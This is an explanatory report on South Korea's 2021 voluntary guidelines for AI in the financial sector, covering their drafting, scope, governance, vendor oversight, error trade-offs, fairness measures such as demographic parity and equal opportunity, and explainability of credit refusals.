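# South Korea's 2021 AI Guidelines for the Financial Sector

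## Why the regulator wrote the guidelines and why it made them voluntary

On 8 July 2021 South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) published guidelines on how banks, insurers, brokers, card companies and other financial businesses should build and run artificial intelligence (AI) that affects their customers. Seven clauses covered purpose and scope, internal governance, the four stages of an AI system's life cycle (planning, development, testing and operation) and outsourced work. The FSC issued the text as a best-practice standard (모범규준), a model rule that carries no penalty. A revised text built on seven principles replaced the guidelines on 22 June 2026. 류 (2026), in *정부, 금융 AI '7대 원칙' 22일 전격 시행…망분리 완화·AX 규율체계 구축 속도*, a report in the Electronic Times, called the revision a complete overhaul, though the guidelines remained self-regulatory (FSC, 2026).

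Two bodies oversee Korean finance. The FSC describes itself as a government agency with statutory authority over financial policy and regulatory supervision. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) works under it and carries out the inspections. According to Song's *Is the Financial Supervisory Service Not a Public Institution*, the FSS is a special corporation rather than a ministry, and financial companies fund it through supervisory fees. The two bodies announced the guidelines together, according to *금융분야 AI 가이드라인의 주요 내용*, 백's 2021 summary for the Korea Insurance Research Institute. They had stronger tools available. The FSC could have sought legislation, or the FSS could have issued administrative guidance (행정지도), which, like the guidelines, is not law but comes from the body that inspects the firm.

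### AI in Korean finance around 2021

By mid-2020, Korean firms were using AI in sales, risk assessment and back-office work. The FSC collected examples in a press release, *코로나 이후 시대의 디지털 대전환을 선도하기 위해 금융분야 인공지능(AI)을 활성화하겠습니다* (2020). KakaoBank's chatbot handled 39% of customer consultations in May 2020. Shinhan's brokerage ran a robo-adviser, a program that proposes investment portfolios suited to each client. An app from the Industrial Bank of Korea monitored phone calls and warned users when a conversation resembled a voice-phishing scam. The software company Duzon Bizon sold a machine-learning model that scored the credit of businesses, and a start-up called Persona had an AI agent that handled insurance sales by telephone, from first enquiry to signed contract. Both operated under the regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out new services under relaxed rules. KB Kookmin Bank had automated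 183 clerical tasks and estimated that this saved 1.25 million working hours a year.

Most of the activity involved the simpler uses on this list. 이 (2021), in *'금융분야 AI 가이드라인' 및 금융권의 대응*, a brief for the Korea Development Bank, cited a May 2021 survey of six Korean banks that used AI mainly for chatbots and clerical automation, while large banks abroad were already applying it to investment and wealth management.

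The same brief cited two controversies as reasons for public distrust. In 2021 Iruda, a Korean chatbot, made discriminatory and hateful remarks about women, disabled people and gay people. In 2019 critics alleged that Apple's credit card gave men limits ten or more times higher than women of equal creditworthiness. (New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.) Neither case involved a Korean financial firm, and Iruda had nothing to do with finance, so they were evidence of public distrust more than of harm to Korean borrowers. That distrust still seems to have influenced the guidelines. *금융분야 AI 개발활용 안내서* (2022), a practical companion to the guidelines, later described them as minimum rules for a technology that carried a risk of discrimination and whose safety the public did not yet trust enough.

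The financial industry was also asking for guidelines because it could not tell what the law allowed, according to Park's *Creating an AI-Friendly Environment by Financial Authorities* (April 2021). Kookmin Bank was about to install AI kiosks in its branches, and Park expected that guidelines could allow such machines to recommend and sell products as well as give information.

### A year of drafting

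The FSC convened a working group on 16 July 2020, two days after the government launched its "Korean New Deal", a stimulus plan that included spreading AI through every industry. The group's name referred to promoting AI in finance, and it had four subgroups: regulation, data infrastructure, consumer protection, and the use of AI in compliance and supervision. Shinhan, Hana, KB, Woori, NongHyup and the Industrial Bank of Korea sent people, as did Microsoft, Samsung SDS and several smaller AI companies. The FSS, two academics (Koh Hak-soo of Seoul National University and Kang Hyung-koo of Hanyang University) and a lawyer in private practice also took part, but the membership list included no consumer organisation.

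At that point the FSC expected to finish in about four months and hoped to cover more than it eventually did. In its 2020 release, it suggested that practical guidelines might settle the legal status of AI, who owns the copyright in an algorithm, how firms may use pseudonymised data and how customers get compensation. It also mentioned putting the consumer-protection standards into legislation as well as guidelines. By July 2021 the FSC had dropped copyright and legal status, and had set legislation aside for the time being.

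Koh and six colleagues wrote the first draft as commissioned research between October 2020 and March 2021. According to Park, they recommended that firms set up governance for AI risk, assess the social impact of each use, keep systems under human control, check the quality of training data, and test for performance, fairness and explainability. The final text kept all of these recommendations in some form.

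Doh Kyu-sang, then vice chairman of the FSC, took the draft to a meeting of the commission's digital finance council on 13 April 2021. In the FSC's *7th Digital Finance Meeting Discusses Guidelines on the Use of AI Technologies* (2021), he gave three aims for AI policy: shared data and test facilities, guidelines that would deal with bias in a balanced way, and protection against deepfakes and other AI-assisted fraud. He also warned that financial companies using similar algorithms could all lean in the same direction and make markets less stable. The final guidelines did not address this risk. The FSC consulted six industry associations in May and June and revised the draft. It announced the result on 8 July at a meeting that Doh also chaired.

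### The argument for "weak regulation"

The FSC gave its reasons for making the guidelines voluntary on a single page of the paper it presented at that meeting, *금융분야 AI 가이드라인 및 주요 검토 필요사항* (2021). It called the approach it wanted "weak regulation" (약한 규제).

The argument began with twelve foreign documents, which the paper ranked by strength. It classed only three as legal regulation: the European Commission's draft AI regulation, a draft from the international association of securities regulators, and a reporting duty imposed by India's securities board. The other nine were guidance, strategies or reports, including guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission and the British data protection authority, and Singapore's principles for AI in finance. Most of the twelve had similar content, whatever their form: principles of use, internal governance, and some procedure for audit or assessment.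 On this view, Korea could adopt that content without the burden of law. This is reasonable, but it overlooks the main thing law adds, which is consequences for firms that ignore the content. The paper also conceded that other countries had begun to move towards binding rules.

Korean law already covered some uses of AI in finance. The paper cited the Credit Information Act, which lets people challenge an automated credit evaluation, and the Capital Markets Act, which regulates robo-advisers. It also described a draft decree under the Insurance Business Act on voice bots that explain insurance products. Insurers would have to obtain the customer's consent beforehand, stop the bot at once on request, and have a human agent ready to answer questions in real time. The guidelines were meant to add voluntary standards to these binding rules, which covered only some services. The paper cited no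 equivalent statute for fraud detection, for example.

Then there was the variety of the uses themselves. A chatbot that misreads a question and a model that turns down a mortgage do different kinds of damage, and a single detailed rulebook would fit one of them badly. The FSC's answer was to regulate in two tiers:

- The guidelines formed the upper tier, a general best-practice standard for the whole financial sector.
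- Below them would come self-regulation by each part of the industry, with working rules for particular services, to remove the uncertainty that general language leaves in daily operation.

Finally, the FSC planned to apply only the minimum of rules it thought necessary while the market was young. Once AI was in wide use, it would consider moving to systematic and uniform legislation, organised by function and by sector. The survey of six banks and Park's reporting both support the premise that the market was young. But the FSC committed only to considering legislation, and the paper gave no date, level of adoption or type of incident that would trigger the move to law.

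Making the guidelines voluntary was also in keeping with what other Korean authorities were doing. *금융분야 AI 가이드라인 도입 추진과 시사점* (이 and 박, 2021), a briefing from the National Assembly's research service, listed four AI policies and guidelines that government bodies had issued in the seven months before July 2021. They included a privacy self-checklist from the data protection commission and principles for media recommendation systems from the broadcasting regulator. The law firm Lee & Ko saw the privacy checklist, the media principles and the FSC's guidelines as part of the same trend towards self-regulation.

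### Scope, and how much each firm could decide

Clause 1 of *금융분야 AI 운영 가이드라인* (2021) covered any financial firm that used AI, directly or indirectly, or meant to use it, in providing financial services or products. It also covered non-financial firms that did so in related services such as recommending financial products or scoring credit, which brought in credit bureaus and technology companies. The guidelines defined an AI system broadly, as any human-designed software or hardware that gathers and interprets data and then chooses the best action towards a given goal. This definition is not limited to machine learning.

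The guidelines excluded AI that did not affect customers, such as systems for managing staff or simply improving efficiency. This left out a good deal of the banks' AI, since clerical automation was one of its two most common uses. According to Park, Shinhan Bank had used its own algorithm in early 2021 to reassign 2,414 employees. The guidelines did not cover systems of that kind, no matter how much they affected employees.

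It was somewhat unclear when the guidelines applied to non-financial firms. The clause covered them outright, but Lee & Ko told clients that the guidelines "may be applied" where a use of AI posed a high risk to consumers, such as a credit bureau's scoring. The difference probably comes from the FSC's paper, which said the detailed sector rules would concentrate on the large financial industries and extend to credit bureaus and electronic payment firms where the risk looked serious.

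The sources differ on whether a firm within the scope could decline to apply the guidelines. The English press release from the FSC (2021) said that all financial and finance-related institutions offering customer services with AI "should follow the guideline". The Korean paper of the same day said that each institution would decide for itself whether to apply it, taking account of the nature of its AI service. Clause 1 lies somewhere between these, allowing a firm to adjust the scope of application after weighing the type of service and the type and number of customers, provided that the adjustment did not undermine the guidelines' two purposes of promoting AI and securing customers' trust.

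Under the paper's wording, a bank could set the whole text aside for a given service, whereas the clause would only let it narrow the guidelines, and it would need a reason why doing so left customers' trust intact. The clause is the better guide because it is part of the guidelines themselves. It is also consistent with the English "should" if that word is read as a recommendation. On this reading, the guidelines applied by default, but a firm could narrow them with good reason. 백 read the clause in roughly this way, as a power to adjust the guidelines within their spirit.

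Several provisions of the guidelines were worded in Korean as obligations, for instance that a firm must assess potential harm and must tell customers about their means of redress. But none of the seven clauses contained a sanction, a duty to report compliance or a procedure for the FSC or the FSS to check a firm's reasons for narrowing the scope. Firms also had discretion over the strictest category, high-risk services, meaning those that could seriously harm a person's rights, safety or freedom. The FSC's paper gave credit scoring, loan screening and insurance screening as examples but left each firm to decide whether its own system qualified and so needed the extra safeguards. The guidelines did not provide for anyone else to review that decision, though firms' duties under existing statutes were unaffected.

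### The planned timetable

The FSC wanted the guidelines in full use by the end of 2021. It published them in July and left the remaining months for preparation, saying firms needed time to write ethical principles and risk policies that were more than a formality. A drafting group was to produce the second tier during the third quarter. Some of its rules would apply to sectors that already relied heavily on AI, with banks, investment firms and card companies named first. Others would apply to particular functions: credit scoring, chatbots and other customer service, and the legal duty to explain a product to its buyer.

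The sector rules were also meant to reduce legal uncertainty, which made them more useful to firms than the general text. Financial statutes assumed a human employee, so a bank could not be sure that a machine doing the same job would satisfy them. The FSC intended the detailed rules to describe, for example, a way of designing and running an AI system that would count as compliance with existing law. Banks had been asking for this certainty since before the draft appeared, but the FSC did not introduce detailed guidelines, which covered five areas of use, until August 2022 (FSC, 2022).

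## What the guidelines asked of governance, data and outside contractors

When the FSC announced the guidelines, it grouped their content under four values. The law firm Lee & Ko explained them to its clients in English:

- Responsibility: the whole company works to recognise and control the risks of an AI service.
- Accuracy and safety: the firm manages the quality of its training data strictly and protects personal data.
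- Transparency and fairness: the service meets reasonable and fair standards and fits social norms.
- Consumer rights: customers can understand the service and use their rights at least as well as they could without AI.

The FSC's English release added a fifth item, equivalent safeguards for services that contractors develop or run. In the guidelines themselves, clause 1 covered scope, clause 2 covered governance, clauses 3 to 6 covered the four life-cycle stages in order, and clause 7 covered outsourcing.

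This order suits a firm that builds its own system, but when a firm buys a finished model, someone else has already made most of the decisions in clauses 3 to 5. For example, a small regional bank with no data scientists might buy a model from a software vendor to score personal loan applicants and recommend approval or refusal.

### "Must" and "make efforts"

The bank's compliance staff would have noticed that the Korean text varied in how firmly it put things.

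| Wording | What it applied to |
|---|---|
| "Must" | Assessing potential harm at the planning stage; protecting sensitive personal data; telling customers about the use of AI and their means of redress |
| "Make efforts" | Adopting explainable AI; correcting unfair results; improving explanations; guarding against misuse and attack |
| Plain instruction ("the firm establishes ...") | Ethics principles, roles and risk policy; the approval officer; human control; data quality; performance targets and monitoring; contractors |
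| "May" | Setting up an ethics committee; using AI flexibly; letting the approval officer hold another post; narrowing the scope |

Most provisions were plain instructions, a common form in Korean rules, and it is unclear whether the FSC meant them to be weaker than "must". The authorities changed the instructions on ethics principles and risk policy to "must" when they restated them in the 2022 guide, the practical companion to the guidelines, which suggests that they saw little difference. But the FSC's July 2021 paper only "recommended" naming an approval officer, although the provision itself was a plain instruction.

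In their briefing for the National Assembly, 이 and 박 also complained that firms could not tell what counted as "appropriate" or "best" measures, and that this vagueness could itself become a burden. They suggested a self-checklist that separated duties from recommendations, as the data protection commission's privacy checklist did. That checklist required firms to have a procedure for responding to data leaks, but only recommended voluntary privacy work.

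### Three internal controls

Clause 2 asked firms for three internal controls, which Kim, in *Financial Services Commission Unveils 'AI Guidelines in Finance'*, described as a triple-layered system.

The guidelines called first for written ethics principles suited to the firm's values and its main uses of AI. For example, a small bank might write that it will not refuse anyone a loan for reasons unrelated to their ability to repay.

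Second, the guidelines asked firms to define in detail who does what, and with what responsibility and authority, at every stage of the system's life. The FSC's paper listed eight typical jobs, including assessing the impact of AI, handling customers' objections, managing models and training data, and explaining problems to the supervisor. A firm could also set up an AI ethics committee. A small bank could reasonably do without a committee, but it would still have to assign each of these jobs, probably to people who already had others.

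The third control was a risk management policy. The English release described this as a system for the "potential risks of privacy breach", which is much narrower than the Korean provision. The Korean text covered any potential risk from the use of AI, so a wrongly refused loan mattered as well as a data leak. The policy had to deal with four subjects:

- systems for protecting consumers' rights
- management of AI models and training data
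- communication with the supervisory authorities when a problem arose
- promotion of a culture of responsibility for AI within the firm

The FSC's paper made more specific suggestions. Before adopting a system, a firm would review its suitability and likely impact, and consider what to put in the purchase contract. It would have procedures for internal audit and for testing bias, performance and security. It would also decide how to handle objections, what to do if the system failed, how far people should intervene, and when to retrain the model. The provision on communicating with the authorities was looser, and did not specify how serious a problem had to be or how soon the firm should raise it.

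The first "must" applied at the planning stage, when the bank had to assess the model's social, economic and cultural effects and the harm it could do. Here that would mean asking which applicants might lose access to credit if the model was wrong, and whether they could borrow from another lender.

### High-risk services and the approval officer

The guidelines set higher expectations for firms that ran high-risk services, meaning those that could seriously harm a person. The FSC's paper described these services as AI that leads to direct discrimination in whether someone can obtain or keep a financial contract. For comparison, it reproduced the European Commission's proposed risk levels, which put credit scoring in the high-risk group and chatbots in a lower one.

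A firm with a high-risk service was to set up internal controls and an approval procedure, and name an approval officer senior enough to take responsibility. The officer could also be the chief risk officer, the chief information security officer or the person responsible for protecting credit information, so Kim overstated the requirement in reporting that firms had to designate "a separate person in charge". This flexibility is a practical concession to banks with few executives. If the chief risk officer takes the role, it also keeps approval outside the lending department, which has the most to gain from a fast model. But the provision did not list what the officer should check before approving a system.

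The bank's own assessment determined whether it needed an approval officer, even though loan screening was one of the FSC's examples. According to the paper, firms were left to decide this because individual cases and functions differ.

The 2022 guide shows how much room this left. It described a sample bank that graded its credit scoring and loan screening as follows:

- High risk: AI entirely replaces the decision.
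- Medium risk: a person takes part in the decision, but the AI could affect the customer adversely.
- Low risk: a person takes part, and the bank uses the AI only in the customer's favour.

Suppose our small bank has a loan officer click to confirm each of the model's recommendations. Under this scheme, its service drops from high to medium risk. The guide allowed a firm with no high-risk systems to skip the check on approval procedures, so the bank would no longer need an approval officer. The loan officer's confirmation helps an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses only if the officer really examines the case and sometimes overrules the model.

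The scheme's lighter grade gives firms a reason to keep a human reviewer, who reduces the risk when given enough time, information and authority. The scheme was only an illustration, and the same guide gave unfair discrimination in loan screening as an example of high risk. The guide also advised firms to have the chief risk officer or an internal committee approve the risk policy, and to review the policy at least once a year. These checks are useful against careless grading but less effective against a grade that suits the firm, because everyone involved works for it. The sample scheme also depended on whether a person took part, while the definition in the guidelines depended on how much harm the service could do.

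Many firms may never have graded their systems. The FSS surveyed 118 financial companies in April 2025 and found that about 85% had no AI ethics principles or risk management standards, according to Digital Today. Some of them may have used little AI, but a firm without standards has no consistent way to decide which of its services are high-risk.

The authorities later reduced this discretion. In 2023 the FSC introduced a verification system for credit bureaus' AI scoring models, which added a check beyond the bureaus' own assessment (FSC 2023). In January 2026 the FSS proposed a risk management framework. Digital Today reported that it treated loan screening as high-risk whatever grade a firm's own scoring produced, because the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, counts loan screening as "high-impact". The framework was voluntary, and Asia Economy's *Financial Supervisory Service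 to Implement AI Risk Management in the Financial Sector* reported that firms could relax it or apply only parts of it, but they had to comply with the Act. In Korea Economic Daily's *Environmental Shifts for AI in Finance*, the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee expected that risk grading would still need extensive discussion in practice.

### Human control over important decisions

Clause 3 let firms use AI flexibly. But where AI replaced human decision-making entirely or in an important decision, the firm was to design the system so that the firm could supervise and control it effectively and remain accountable. The clause did not require a person to approve every loan.

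The condition applied whether or not the firm called the service high-risk, so a medium grade alone would not have exempted our bank. The bank could still have argued that its loan officer, not the model, made the decision. The 2022 guide let firms skip the corresponding check where AI did not replace important decisions and people were heavily involved, so the loan officer's click might have exempted the bank from this safeguard too.

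The FSC illustrated human control with the draft decree on insurance voice bots, which would let a customer stop the bot or turn to a human agent. That makes sense when a machine is explaining a product, but it would do little for customers if a model refused them a loan. They would need a person who could reopen the decision.

An annex to the FSC's paper was more useful for a lender. It summarised risk-reduction strategies from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), including a mechanism for an operator to take over from the AI and procedures for people to intervene in final decisions. Our bank could apply this by keeping a way to return to manual screening and by sending certain cases to a loan officer, such as applicants with short credit histories or scores close to the cut-off. It could also record how often loan officers overruled the model, since a figure near zero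 would suggest that nobody was really reviewing its recommendations.

### Training data and personal information

Clause 4 asked firms to check the source, quality and bias of their training data, and to consider ways to improve it, such as regular updates. The FSC's paper gave examples such as documenting the data's format, looking for missing, duplicate or inconsistent entries, and collecting enough unbiased data.

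A dataset can pass the clerical checks and still be unsuitable for a bank's borrowers. If a vendor trained its model on salaried workers in Seoul but the bank lends mainly to farmers and shopkeepers with seasonal incomes, the model might treat an ordinary winter dip as a sign of financial trouble. The instruction to examine bias should have led the bank to check who was in the data, but the guidelines did not specify how to measure bias or how much was acceptable. The 2022 guide more directly told lenders to confirm that the training data represented the people the model would assess.

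The wording was firmer on sensitive personal data. The provision covered the category in the Personal Information Protection Act that includes health, political views and criminal records, as well as similar information about private life. A firm using such data had to take sufficient protective measures, such as obtaining consent in advance or removing identifying details. It also had to assess whether it needed the data and ensure there was no possibility of re-identification, leakage or misuse.

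No firm could guarantee that last part if it were read literally. The FSC's own paper cited ISO's warnings that AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, that someone may re-identify people in data stripped of names, and that an attacker can extract private information by querying a model. The first is the most likely problem for our bank. Regular card payments to a dialysis clinic would reveal an applicant's health problems even if the bank never asked about them. Consent may not help much, because a person who needs a loan is unlikely to refuse. Asking whether the model needs the card data at all would probably protect applicants more.

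### Monitoring and security

Before launch, the bank would also choose measures of performance and fairness and check whether the model could give reasons for its results. Once the model was running, the bank had to tell customers about the AI and how to seek redress, according to clause 6. It also had to monitor performance periodically and consider whether the model needed retraining.

The guidelines set no interval for checking an AI system's performance, and the examples in the 2022 guide ranged from monthly to yearly. The interval is hard to choose for lending, because borrowers can take months or years to default and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A bank would also need earlier signals, such as a change in the kinds of people applying or in the spread of their scores.

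The guidelines named two kinds of attack on AI systems. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the data a model learns from, for instance by inserting false records showing that fraudulent borrowers repaid. In an adversarial attack, someone crafts an input to make a working model err, such as a loan application with details chosen to push the score over the cut-off. Firms were to check whether customers or outsiders could misuse the system in these ways, and to "make efforts" to minimise misuse with the technology available.

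Firms were also to arrange for continuous notice of security weaknesses in their development tools, including open-source software, and to try to build the "best" security system. 이 and 박 objected to the word "best," among others. A small bank cannot match the security spending of a national one, and the guidelines did not specify whether "best" depended on a firm's size. The FSC followed up in April 2023 with a separate security guideline for AI in finance.

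### Buying from an outside vendor

Clause 7 extended all of this to contractors. Its general aim was that outsourcing should not make an AI system riskier than one the firm built and ran itself. Our bank would write a risk guideline for the vendor, based on its own ethics principles and risk policy, and set up regular reporting and checks on whether the vendor followed it.

The FSC's paper also allowed a small firm that obtained AI only through contractors to use the contractor guideline in place of a risk management policy. This bank could therefore write one document instead of two, but the document would still need to cover matters the vendor cannot decide, such as how the bank will answer a refused applicant and when it will contact the FSS.

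For high-risk services, the bank was to carry out strict checks in advance. It would review the vendor's development and operating plans, including the data used, the likelihood of risks and the steps taken against them. It would also agree procedures for acting on and reporting any harm to consumers. The 2022 guide let firms skip these checks for outsourced services that were not high-risk, and the bank assigned the risk grade itself. A medium grade could remove both the approval officer and the closest review of the vendor, which is a poor result when the bank did not build the model and knows little about how it works.

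Even a conscientious bank might struggle to carry out the checks. The guidelines gave it no right to see the vendor's training data or code, so it would have to negotiate access in the contract, and a small bank may have little bargaining power. The paper did suggest considering AI-specific issues during procurement, when the bank would have the most leverage.

Dependence on vendors seems common. At a 2026 forum, Ewha Womans University professor Chae Sang-mi presented a survey in which only 10% of financial firms using AI had developed their own models and 46% could not fully track where and how they used AI, according to Herald Business' *Fintech Industry Association holds first 'AI financial regulation' forum*. Without a full list of its AI systems, a firm cannot check all the vendors that supply them. The survey mixed Korean and foreign firms, so the figures may not hold for Korea.

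Finally, the guidelines asked the bank and the vendor to agree on clear terms for liability and a procedure for compensating customers, so that a dispute between them would not delay payment. The guidelines left the two companies to settle in their contract how to split the cost. For example, if the vendor's model misread applicants' income, the contract might have the bank compensate them first and then recover the money from the vendor.

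## How the guidelines treated errors, fairness, explanations and consumer rights

Under clause 5 of the guidelines, firms were expected to weigh the trade-offs between different kinds of error, and the harm each does to customers, when they chose performance measures and targets. Even a well-built lending model, for example, rejects some applicants who would have repaid and approves some who will not. With a given model, a bank can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

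### Which errors to avoid

The clause left open which error was worse. In the paper that accompanied the guidelines, the FSC advised that services that open access to finance, such as credit scoring, loan screening and insurance screening, should minimise wrongful refusals. Services that look for fraud or breaches of regulation should minimise missed violations.

A practical reading of the lending advice is that a bank first decides how many bad loans it can bear, then looks for the model and cut-off that refuse the fewest creditworthy people within that limit. A bank could not follow the advice literally, because the only sure way to avoid wrongful refusals is to approve everyone. The FSC acknowledged that tighter screening to keep out bad risks also turns away more good ones.

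In its advice on fraud detection, the FSC told firms to minimise "false positives", by which it meant missed fraud. It treated legitimate cases as positive, as lenders do with creditworthy applicants, so a fraudulent payment that the system let through was a false positive. Fraud detection usually treats fraud as the positive case, so a false positive is a false alarm, such as a block on an honest customer's card. An engineer who read the advice in the usual sense might make the system less sensitive, and it would then miss more fraud.

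The 2022 guide used the clearer terms "detection rate" and "false detection rate", and it put more emphasis on false alarms. In one of its examples, a bank monitored a fraud model before launch to find a cut-off that would spare honest customers blocked payments and extra identity checks. The guide also noted that firms rarely stopped a payment based on the model's score alone.

For lending, the guide's sample banks mostly tracked how well a model separated good borrowers from bad ones overall, and whether the spread of scores had shifted over time. Both measures are useful, but neither shows how many creditworthy people are refused at the bank's cut-off. A bank could therefore copy these examples without learning whether it was following the FSC's advice on errors.

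### Two measures of fairness

Firms were also to choose a fairness measure and a target, and to try to improve the model by technical and managerial means if they found an imbalance. The FSC's paper suggested two measures. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given".

Demographic parity asks for equal approval rates across groups:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model correctly classes as creditworthy:

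P(approved | creditworthy, group A) = P(approved | creditworthy, group B)

The FSC suggested demographic parity where a firm needs to consider equal results for a particular group, for example to widen access for people excluded from finance. It suggested equal opportunity for credit scoring, loan screening and insurance screening.

The two can conflict. For example, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the rest.

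| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 80 | 50 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 72 | 45 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 2 | 5 |
| Total approved | 74 | 50 |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 90% in both groups, but it fails demographic parity, because it approves 74 people in group A and 50 in group B. A group whose creditworthy share is *b* has an approval rate of 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*), or 0.1 + 0.8*b*. The groups differ by 0.3 in *b*, so their approval rates differ by 0.24. That gap will remain as long as the model has the same error rates in both groups.

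To reach demographic parity, the bank could raise group B to 74 approvals. If it kept the true positive rate at 90%, it would approve 29 of the group's 50 uncreditworthy applicants instead of 5. About 39% of the group's loans would then go to uncreditworthy applicants, up from 10%. The bank could instead cut group A to 50 approvals, but it would then have to refuse at least 30 creditworthy applicants. These outcomes are a good reason to prefer equal opportunity for ordinary lending. Demographic parity makes more sense if a lender suspects that its records understate group B's creditworthiness, or if it has accepted higher losses to widen access.

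But the FSC's two categories overlap. A loan designed for people excluded from mainstream finance still involves loan screening, so both suggestions apply to it. The guidelines set no thresholds and left the choice of measure to the firm. One bank could choose equal opportunity and find the model in the example fair, while another bank with an identical model could choose demographic parity and have to try to improve it. A firm could also choose its measure after seeing the results, although clause 5 asked it to consider how each measure would affect customers.

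Equal opportunity is also harder to check than demographic parity, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the example, it would not know that eight of the people it turned away in group A were creditworthy. It would have to estimate that number, perhaps from how refused applicants later repaid other lenders.

The 2022 guide illustrated another kind of test, in which a sample bank considered revising its model if people in otherwise similar circumstances differed by three or more internal credit grades according to education, sex, age or religion. This would catch large gaps, but a two-grade penalty for every woman would pass unless it also breached the bank's separate fairness target.

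For fraud detection, the guide let firms decide whether to correct bias. It explained that models aimed at a particular sex or age group were much better at catching crimes such as voice phishing, and so protected more victims. That is a fair reason to watch over likely victims, but it does not help honest customers if the system flags their payments more often because of their age.

### Borrowers with thin credit histories

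Equal opportunity depends on knowing who is creditworthy, but lenders have little information about millions of Koreans. In the legal study *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*, 장 reported that about 12.1 million people had no loan or credit card activity in the three years to the end of 2022. Only 1,373 of them had a credit score of 800 or more out of 1,000. Many people with thin credit histories are young adults starting work, homemakers or older people.

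장 argued that scoring systems are likely to underrate these people's ability to repay, and a fairness test can miss this kind of error. Suppose that 60 people in group B would repay, but the bank's data identify only 50 of them. The model approves 45 of those 50. It approves the other 10 at the same 10% rate as applicants it considers poor risks, so only one of them gets a loan. The real true positive rate is 46 out of 60, or 77%, but the bank measures 90% and concludes that it has treated the groups equally.

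Lenders can try to make up for missing credit history with alternative data, such as phone bills, utility payments and online purchases. 장 cited a 2006 American study in which adding phone and utility payments to credit models raised loan approvals by about 10% and reduced the risk of default. But people with little credit history then have to reveal more of their private lives than other borrowers to get the same loan.

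The new data can also act as a proxy for a trait the lender should not use, as when an address indicates someone's region of origin. The 2022 guide described a bank that removed sex, education, age, region, religion and race from its training data. This is sensible but does not remove proxies for those traits. To find the proxies, the bank would have to compare results across groups, which requires knowing or estimating who belongs to each group.

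The best Korean example of unfair scoring in 장's study predates widespread AI lending and scored education directly rather than through a proxy. In 2008 Shinhan Bank introduced a credit model that gave high-school graduates 13 points and people with postgraduate degrees 54. The Board of Audit and Inspection found that the bank refused 44,368 applicants between 2008 and 2011, 14,138 of them because of their education. It objected that the bank already counted occupation and salary, so adding education counted the same advantage twice. The Financial Consumer Protection Act later prohibited discrimination based on education. An AI model could produce a similar pattern without being given education scores if it learned from data that closely tracked schooling.

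장 also criticised both fairness measures for their possible long-run effects. Demographic parity could push lenders to approve people who cannot repay, whose debts would then grow and whose credit scores would fall. In the earlier example, this risk applies to the 29 uncreditworthy people approved in group B. Equal opportunity could instead lead lenders to offer too little credit to a disadvantaged group whose members' scores vary widely. These risks are theoretical, not findings about Korean borrowers, and their severity would depend on the lender and the group. Still, they are a good reason for a bank to track what happens to borrowers after approval, which neither measure does.

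### Which fairness checks people considered most important

Banks that wanted more detailed checks could also look to the fairness checklist for AI credit scoring that 김, 허 and 권 (2022) proposed in *인공지능 기반 금융서비스의 공정성 확보를 위한 체크리스트 제안*. They developed its 12 items, which cover data, algorithms and users, from nine kinds of bias described in earlier research, such as a sample that does not represent the population. They wrote that Korea still had no detailed guidelines for individual financial services, although the 2022 guide had come out three weeks before they submitted the paper.

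The researchers then asked 27 people (eight finance staff, nine AI staff and ten ordinary users) to rank the items. The participants compared areas and items two at a time on a nine-point scale, and the researchers converted their answers into weights. An item's final weight was its weight within its area multiplied by the area's weight.

Data had the highest weight, at 0.466, followed by algorithms at 0.317 and users at 0.217. The groups agreed fairly well on the need for suitable scoring factors but disagreed sharply on some other items. The table gives the weights for four of the 12 items, with each group's ranking in brackets.

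| Item | Finance staff | AI staff | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable scoring factors | 0.165 (1st) | 0.127 (3rd) | 0.118 (1st) |
| Bias in existing training data | 0.066 (8th) | 0.211 (1st) | 0.108 (3rd) |
| Performance measure that fits the purpose | 0.130 (2nd) | 0.053 (9th) | 0.083 (7th) |
| Misinterpretation of results | 0.076 (7th) | 0.058 (8th) | 0.088 (5th) |

김 and colleagues thought finance staff might worry less about bias in old data because they trusted traditional credit scoring. That trust could be a problem if a bank trains its model on its loan officers' past decisions. The performance measure item is relevant to the FSC's advice on errors because it covers how to balance refusing good borrowers against approving bad ones. AI staff ranked it ninth, which suggests that a bank should not leave that decision to its engineers alone.

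The results are only a rough guide to opinion. The two professional groups each had fewer than the 10 to 15 people usually recommended for this method. None of the ordinary users was over 40, and six of the ten were graduate students, so the study did not capture the views of older people with thin credit histories. The researchers drew the checklist from published literature and had not yet tested it on a working credit model.

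### Explaining a refusal

Explainable AI means techniques that give reasons for a model's output in a form people can use. Clauses 4 and 5 called for it in high-risk services and in services where the law already required firms to explain something to the customer. A bank that graded its lending model below high risk could therefore still be covered because of its legal duty to explain. The 2022 guide, however, let firms apply the development-stage check less strictly if people were heavily involved in the decision.

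During development, firms were to consider explainability from the start, find out which techniques were available and "make efforts" to adopt them. During testing, they were to check that the system produced explanations suited to the situation. They also had to try to improve explainability to a "reasonable level", which the guidelines did not define, without damaging the system's stability or reliability. Because firms only had to try, a bank that had looked seriously at the available techniques and found none suitable could keep using an opaque model. The 2022 guide asked such firms to have a valid reason and an alternative.

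In its August 2022 plan for AI in finance, the FSC described why credit decisions had become harder to explain. A traditional credit model used about ten variables and gave points for each, for example 10 points for no late payments in five years and 5 points for one, so customers could see how a late payment affected their score. One bank's AI model also used loyalty points, small mobile payments and phone bills, and complex algorithms can combine such data in ways that are hard to follow. The FSC warned that customers who could not find out why an AI system had refused them would be unable to fix the problem and might lose access to finance for a long time.

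The 2022 guide suggested several techniques for explaining a model's decisions. One was a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and is easier to explain. One sample bank used a traditional points table as its surrogate. Another gave each main input's influence on the result as a percentage and showed that a higher income would have turned a refusal into an approval. The income example is probably more useful to an applicant because it shows what would have to change.

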